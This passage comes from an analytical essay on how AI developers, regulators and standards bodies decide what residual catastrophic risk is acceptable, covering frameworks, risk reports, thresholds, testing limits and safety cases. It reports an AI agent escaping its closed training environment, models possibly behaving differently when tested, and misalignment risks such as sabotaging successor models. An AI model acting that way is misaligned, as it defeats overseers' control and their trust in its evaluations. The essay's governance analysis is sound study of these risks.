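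The companies express that second standard in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition specifies the severity of the harm but not its acceptable probability. When Google DeepMind announced the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote of reducing risks to "manageable levels". Anthropic used to promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has the company report the "remaining absolute risk", defined as the risk left after its mitigations, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

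Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much such wording commits a company to. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each score. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which the researchers wanted expressed as a probability and severity of harm. They argue that a company without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders cannot easily see it weaken.

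The percentages need some caution because the scoring involves judgement, and companies get credit for written commitments whether or not they act on them. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and others. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced. The low marks for risk tolerance are easy to believe, though, since an outsider couldn't tell from any of the phrases quoted above which models fail.

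### Anthropic's move towards marginal risk

Anthropic's policy originally concerned the *absolute* risk from its own models. From September 2023 the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. If that was impossible, it would take the model out of service, or delete it if the risk was theft.

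A footnote in the 2025 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's models would then add only a small risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar clause.

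Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, built the whole policy around that reasoning. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. That could leave the world less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

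Anthropic still makes some firm commitments, but they depend on its competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which can replace its research staff at competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safety or delay. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case that motivated the rewrite. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. It loosened the commitment in anticipation of a situation that it fears but acknowledges has not yet arisen.

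*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to the risk that already exists, for example from competitors' models. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, an account of the benefits of continuing, and a description of its efforts to obtain regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, must both approve.

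Before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively. For example, suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and anyone turned away by one can get the same help from the other. Together the models create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. Withdrawing only one model would not reduce that chance, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. Both then call their share acceptable, even though the total risk is still 1 in 1,000 each year.

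Even if Anthropic is right about what would happen if it alone paused, its argument may not show that the risk is acceptable. The policy partly allows for this by committing Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when the company's own marginal contribution is small.

Whether a risk counts as acceptable also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons compares a model with a world where the best available AI dates from, for example, 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, the threshold doesn't get easier to pass as competitors release more dangerous models, as a comparison with their current models would. The EU code includes a moving baseline, since it exempts a model from the security requirements if a more capable one is freely available for download. The exemption makes sense for each model, because a thief would gain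 little, but it can cover more models each time someone releases a powerful one for download.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

The new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. In the report's most discussed change, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

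Under Anthropic's policy, the rating covers both disasters that a model causes directly and sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, for instance by a model that helps to train its own successors. The report's case for a low rating has eight main claims, most of them about likelihood. One is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The case for a low rating on this point therefore depends much more on the belief that such misalignment is absent than on the safeguards.

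In a later document on its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to increased uncertainty, after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Raising a rating when confidence falls is an appropriate use of a safety margin. But under the policy, the change from "very low" to "low" has no consequence, and there is no rating at which the company must stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, and Anthropic must explain in the report why the benefits justify the risks. "Low" therefore describes the risk that Anthropic has chosen to accept, and the policy does not show whether a rating of "moderate" would have led to a different decision.

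The report also revised an earlier assessment. Anthropic found that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered some use of its models between May 2025 and April 2026. It had rated the remaining risk in the February report without knowing about this gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap as more serious than the misalignment rating. An estimate of residual risk subtracts the safeguards' expected effect, so it is too low when they are not running as described. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, which outsiders would have struggled to find.

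METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning better than the evidence behind it. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing.

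METR had much more access for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since a warning should come before the danger. But a threshold is a poor trigger if a company and a well-informed reviewer cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the report's cut-off date, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

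Readers cannot settle the disagreement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's agreement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but it came nearly four months after the date the assessment covers, and METR had no power to stop anything.

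## Who should set the limit, and does the method work for catastrophic risks?

None of the AI Act, the draft European standard and the Code of Practice sets a level of acceptable residual risk, so in practice the developer chooses it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory national requirements.

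### Developers and governments

Developers know the most about their own systems. They can test a model with its safeguards removed, and they hear of incidents that never become public. Outside readers could not check METR's conclusions from the redacted evidence, and neither could a regulator without access.

But a developer also profits from the release and bears only part of the possible loss. Suppose a hypothetical release would earn a company $5 billion and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so society loses on average unless customers gain a great deal from the release. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, less than the $5 billion it would earn. The company's staff also choose the assumptions behind the 1 in 1,000 estimate.

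Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that worsens the risks, and he wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. This admission is more credible because it goes against his company's commercial interest, although an executive who calls for restraint may also hope to shape the rules.

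A government has a better claim to act for the people at risk, and in 2026 the US government showed it could stop a release. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

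In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials may have thought the risk was too high on 12 June and low enough on 1 July, but nobody outside the administration can tell what limit they used. HSE can also stop dangerous work, but it publishes its limits and the reasons for them.

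State laws require developers to disclose more but let them set their own risk limits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI supported all three laws, Lehane writes.

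California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. HSE's criterion for industrial disasters starts at almost the same number of deaths, but it also sets a maximum frequency, which SB 53 does not. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its framework, but would have no legal standard for judging whether the framework allows too much risk.

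### Standards bodies

CEN and CENELEC could in principle set a figure for Europe, since their committees include engineers who can write testable requirements. But they are private organisations, and the Commission's 2023 request gave them more than technical work. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes the work as including "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights.

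In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the Commission was not doing enough to make this process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, she asked whether the Commission had the in-house expertise to review AI standards and whether it would consider replacing deficient ones with its own specifications.

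In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with meaningfully reviewing a standard's substance before approval. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so. Because that request is the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), someone who read only the headline could easily think she had found against the Commission.

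More openness in the committees would help with the discretionary choices they make, but it would not reveal who decided how much risk is acceptable, because the draft standard leaves that decision to providers, who deliberate in private.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers set limits together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much more capable than people *superintelligence* (AI that far exceeds human abilities) becomes. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

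OpenAI wants to measure progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word of a text with $n$ words, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

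A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts better scores lower. Perplexity is easy to compute, and developers could compare models on the same text if it was in none of their training data. But perplexity does not measure harm. Two models with equal scores can differ greatly in what they can do with tools or after further training, and the score does not reflect safeguards. A limit on perplexity is therefore another capability threshold, and it is less closely tied to any particular harm than a test of biological knowledge is.

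A shared limit would still help with marginal risk, because a company could no longer excuse a release by pointing to a competitor's equivalent model. It would also protect a company that pauses its work from losing ground to competitors that carry on. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment in September. Constantin quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost".

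OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. It says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the text but too harsh on the principle. British safety law also makes the company prove that it has done enough, and this works because a court can reject the proof, but OpenAI's proposal gives nobody that power.

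### Asking the public

Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. How society would decide this is unclear. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests starting by surveying the people affected, or by inferring what people accept from what they do (*revealed preferences*).

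The engineer Chauncey Starr tried the second method in 1969, using data on accidents and economic benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from risks imposed on them. The method works poorly for AI catastrophes. A student who uses a chatbot for homework has perhaps accepted the risk of a wrong answer, but not that of an engineered pandemic, which would also kill people who had never used AI.

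*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants generally found existing risks too high, though they would accept more risk from things they considered more beneficial. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result counts against Starr's method because the participants were living with risks they did not consider acceptable.

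Researchers would struggle to get a numerical risk limit for AI from a survey. When they make a small hypothetical risk ten times smaller, the amount people say they would pay to avoid it often changes by far less than a factor of ten, so an answer of "1 in a million" may mean little more than "very unlikely". Researchers could more sensibly ask whether AI should be held to the same standard as nuclear power. The NRC used this kind of comparison for its safety goals.

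### Accepted and acceptable

Even a perfect survey would show only what people accept, which the philosopher Behnam Taebi argued in 2017 differs from what is *ethically acceptable*. People may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative, and a majority may accept a risk that falls mostly on a minority.

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, build on Taebi's distinction. They argue that robots that keep learning after release can't be fully aligned with human values, so the useful question is when the remaining risk is acceptable. They give three conditions. The risk must be *limited*, taking into account how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm is reversible. It must be *justified*, which depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can get redress. And the judgement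 must be *modifiable* when new facts emerge.

The conditions are useful for judging the university admissions software. Its errors are limited, and the university can correct many of them by rereading the application. But the burden falls more heavily on minority applicants, who aren't told the error rates. The provider would therefore struggle to justify the risk unless rejected applicants could appeal.

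The conditions are harder to apply to OpenAI's September pause. An agent's escape from its closed environment shows that the limits on its behaviour were not credible, so the first condition supports the pause. But it doesn't specify when the limits become credible again, so it doesn't answer the difficult question of when to resume. The second condition may rule out too much. The people at risk had no say in whether OpenAI trained the model, so a strict reading would have forbidden the training long before the escape.

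The third condition is clearest when a developer releases a model for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, so learning later that the model is dangerous changes little. If the model could help cause a catastrophe, the condition seems to rule out the release. Lehane argues that open models can help cybersecurity defenders, and someone who gives that benefit enough weight would reject the condition rather than the release.

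Van Lier and colleagues also write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Regulators accept a risk of catastrophic failure in airliners if it is low enough, so this rule, taken literally, would ground every airliner. They are right that severity deserves special weight, but some probability must be low enough to accept, and their conditions do not help to find it.

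### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made an influential proposal for numerical limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A *risk threshold* is a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to derive capability thresholds, and base most release decisions on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

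The formula for additional attacks, $N \times f \times u$, shows how the derivation might work. Take the same invented figures as before: 100 would-be attackers a year and safeguards that fail against 2% of them. If society tolerates one additional attack in 1,000 years, then

$$100 \times 0.02 \times u \le 0.001$$

so the model may raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. The developer would then look for the test score that corresponds to this increase and make it the capability threshold. The uncertainty has not gone away, because 1,000 attackers instead of 100 would make the permitted increase ten times smaller. But an outsider can now see each assumption and argue with it, which is impossible when a company simply announces a threshold.

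Since 2024 companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without first stating a risk threshold, and the EU code allows them to do so.

Caputo and colleagues recommend using numbers where the evidence supports them, scenarios where it does not, and capability tests only when neither works. They consider cybersecurity the most promising area for numbers. Cybersecurity has an established system for reporting incidents, and AI will probably exploit weak systems before it can break strong ones, so small harms should give warning of larger ones. There is no comparable series of small biological attacks to learn from. The severity of losing control of an AI system is also hard to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary so much.

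The memo also points out that society accepts the combined risk from all the companies. If a government set a total limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and ten developers shared it equally, each could take a risk of 1 in 100,000. An eleventh developer would reduce everyone's share. Aviation regulators can divide a limit among the parts of one aircraft, but no one currently has the authority to divide one among competing AI companies.

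### What testing can establish

Setting a limit is only useful if someone can tell whether a model meets it. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

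For aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the test must run for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. If one failure occurs, the test must run for about 4.7 billion hours in total. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this kind of argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aircraft makers do not try to meet the limit by testing alone.

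AI developers can shorten the test by running many copies of a model at once. A million copies would finish it in 3,000 hours, about four months. But the result is valid only if conditions in the test match those after release. Attackers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, and a method that works on one copy works on all of them. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Testing is much better suited to common, smaller harms. For example, about 30,000 typical conversations without a failure would show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations.

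### When the estimate is wrong

For rarer harms an analyst has to calculate the risk from a theory of how the harm could happen, and the theory may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) work out the consequences in *Probing the Improbable*. Let $A$ mean that the argument behind an estimate is sound, and $X$ that the catastrophe happens. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

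Suppose the argument gives a risk of one in a million but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001$$

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would hardly change this, because nearly all the risk comes from the second term. Reducing the chance of error from 1% to 0.1% would cut the overall risk to about 1 in 90,000.

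One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers may have made no arithmetic errors, but they expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

The weak point of the AI version of this calculation is the figure of 1 in 100, the assumed chance of catastrophe if the argument for safety fails. The model might still be harmless in that case, and a sceptic could inflate any risk by assuming a large enough chance. The accident record constrains this estimate for aircraft, but for AI catastrophes informed people's estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, so the formula cannot settle how dangerous a model is. It does show that a developer should report a risk of one in a million only if it is extremely confident in the reasoning behind that number.

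### Missing hazards and shared failures

An estimate of overall residual risk also leaves out any hazard that nobody has identified, however dangerous it is, so a careless search for hazards can make a model look safer than a thorough one would. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models remain immature.

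Risk estimates for known hazards can also be misleading. If each of three safeguards fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if 1 attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all three, perhaps because the developer built the filters from the same model they monitor, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, however well each safeguard performs when tested alone.

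A model can also become more dangerous after the judgement, when users find better prompts or connect it to new tools. The robots that van Lier and colleagues discuss are an extreme case, because a robot that keeps learning may soon differ from the one that passed the test.

Safety margins like those in the EU code help with changes of a predictable size, but much less with a hazard that nobody has listed, because there is no estimate to add a margin to.

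### Staged release and safety cases

A developer can instead release a model in stages and learn from each one. Van Lier and colleagues propose this for robots, treating their introduction as a social experiment. Developers would first make a robot's behaviour predictable and find a suitable setting for it. They would then evaluate what it learns in public places before allowing it into homes, and could stop at any stage.

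Staged release works well when early failures are small and visible, but badly when the first failure could be the catastrophe or when a model behaves well until it has wide access. In those cases, a first stage without incidents is weak evidence about the next. Staged release also requires early users to be typical of later ones, and a trial with vetted researchers provides little evidence of how terrorists would use the model.

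A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It links each claim to evidence, so that a critic can challenge a particular step. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) welcome AI developers' interest in the method but argue that AI safety cases have drifted from its original form. Many try to show that tests found nothing dangerous once a model was finished. In aerospace, by contrast, the argument for an engine's safety rests on careful decisions throughout its design as well as on testing.

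Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case serves only to rubber-stamp a decision. They cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases can harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The danger seems greatest when the company that wants to release a model both writes the safety case and judges it. Even a safety case written honestly cannot supply missing data, but a reviewer can use it to see which claims have little evidence.

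### Deciding without a good estimate

The probability of an AI catastrophe is worth estimating even if it isn't fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. The same is true of nuclear reactors, so regulators estimate the risk of a particular design under particular operating rules. More importantly, a developer that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision treats the risk as either low enough or too high.

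The decision does not always need a precise estimate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that holding a model back for a year would cause 1,000 deaths by slowing medical research, and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. Releasing the model would then cause more deaths on average than holding it back if the release raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000. Under a British-style test with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to show that the added risk is below 1 in a million. If the developer cannot tell from its evidence whether the added risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, it has not met the test.

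Precaution then favours waiting, even though the delay would lose 1,000 lives a year in this example, but waiting is worthwhile only if the developer uses the time to get better evidence or safeguards. A developer that waits too long can still release the model the next year, although that will not bring back the people who died in the meantime. If it released the model too early and the result was a catastrophe that ended or permanently crippled civilisation, nobody would be able to revise the limit.
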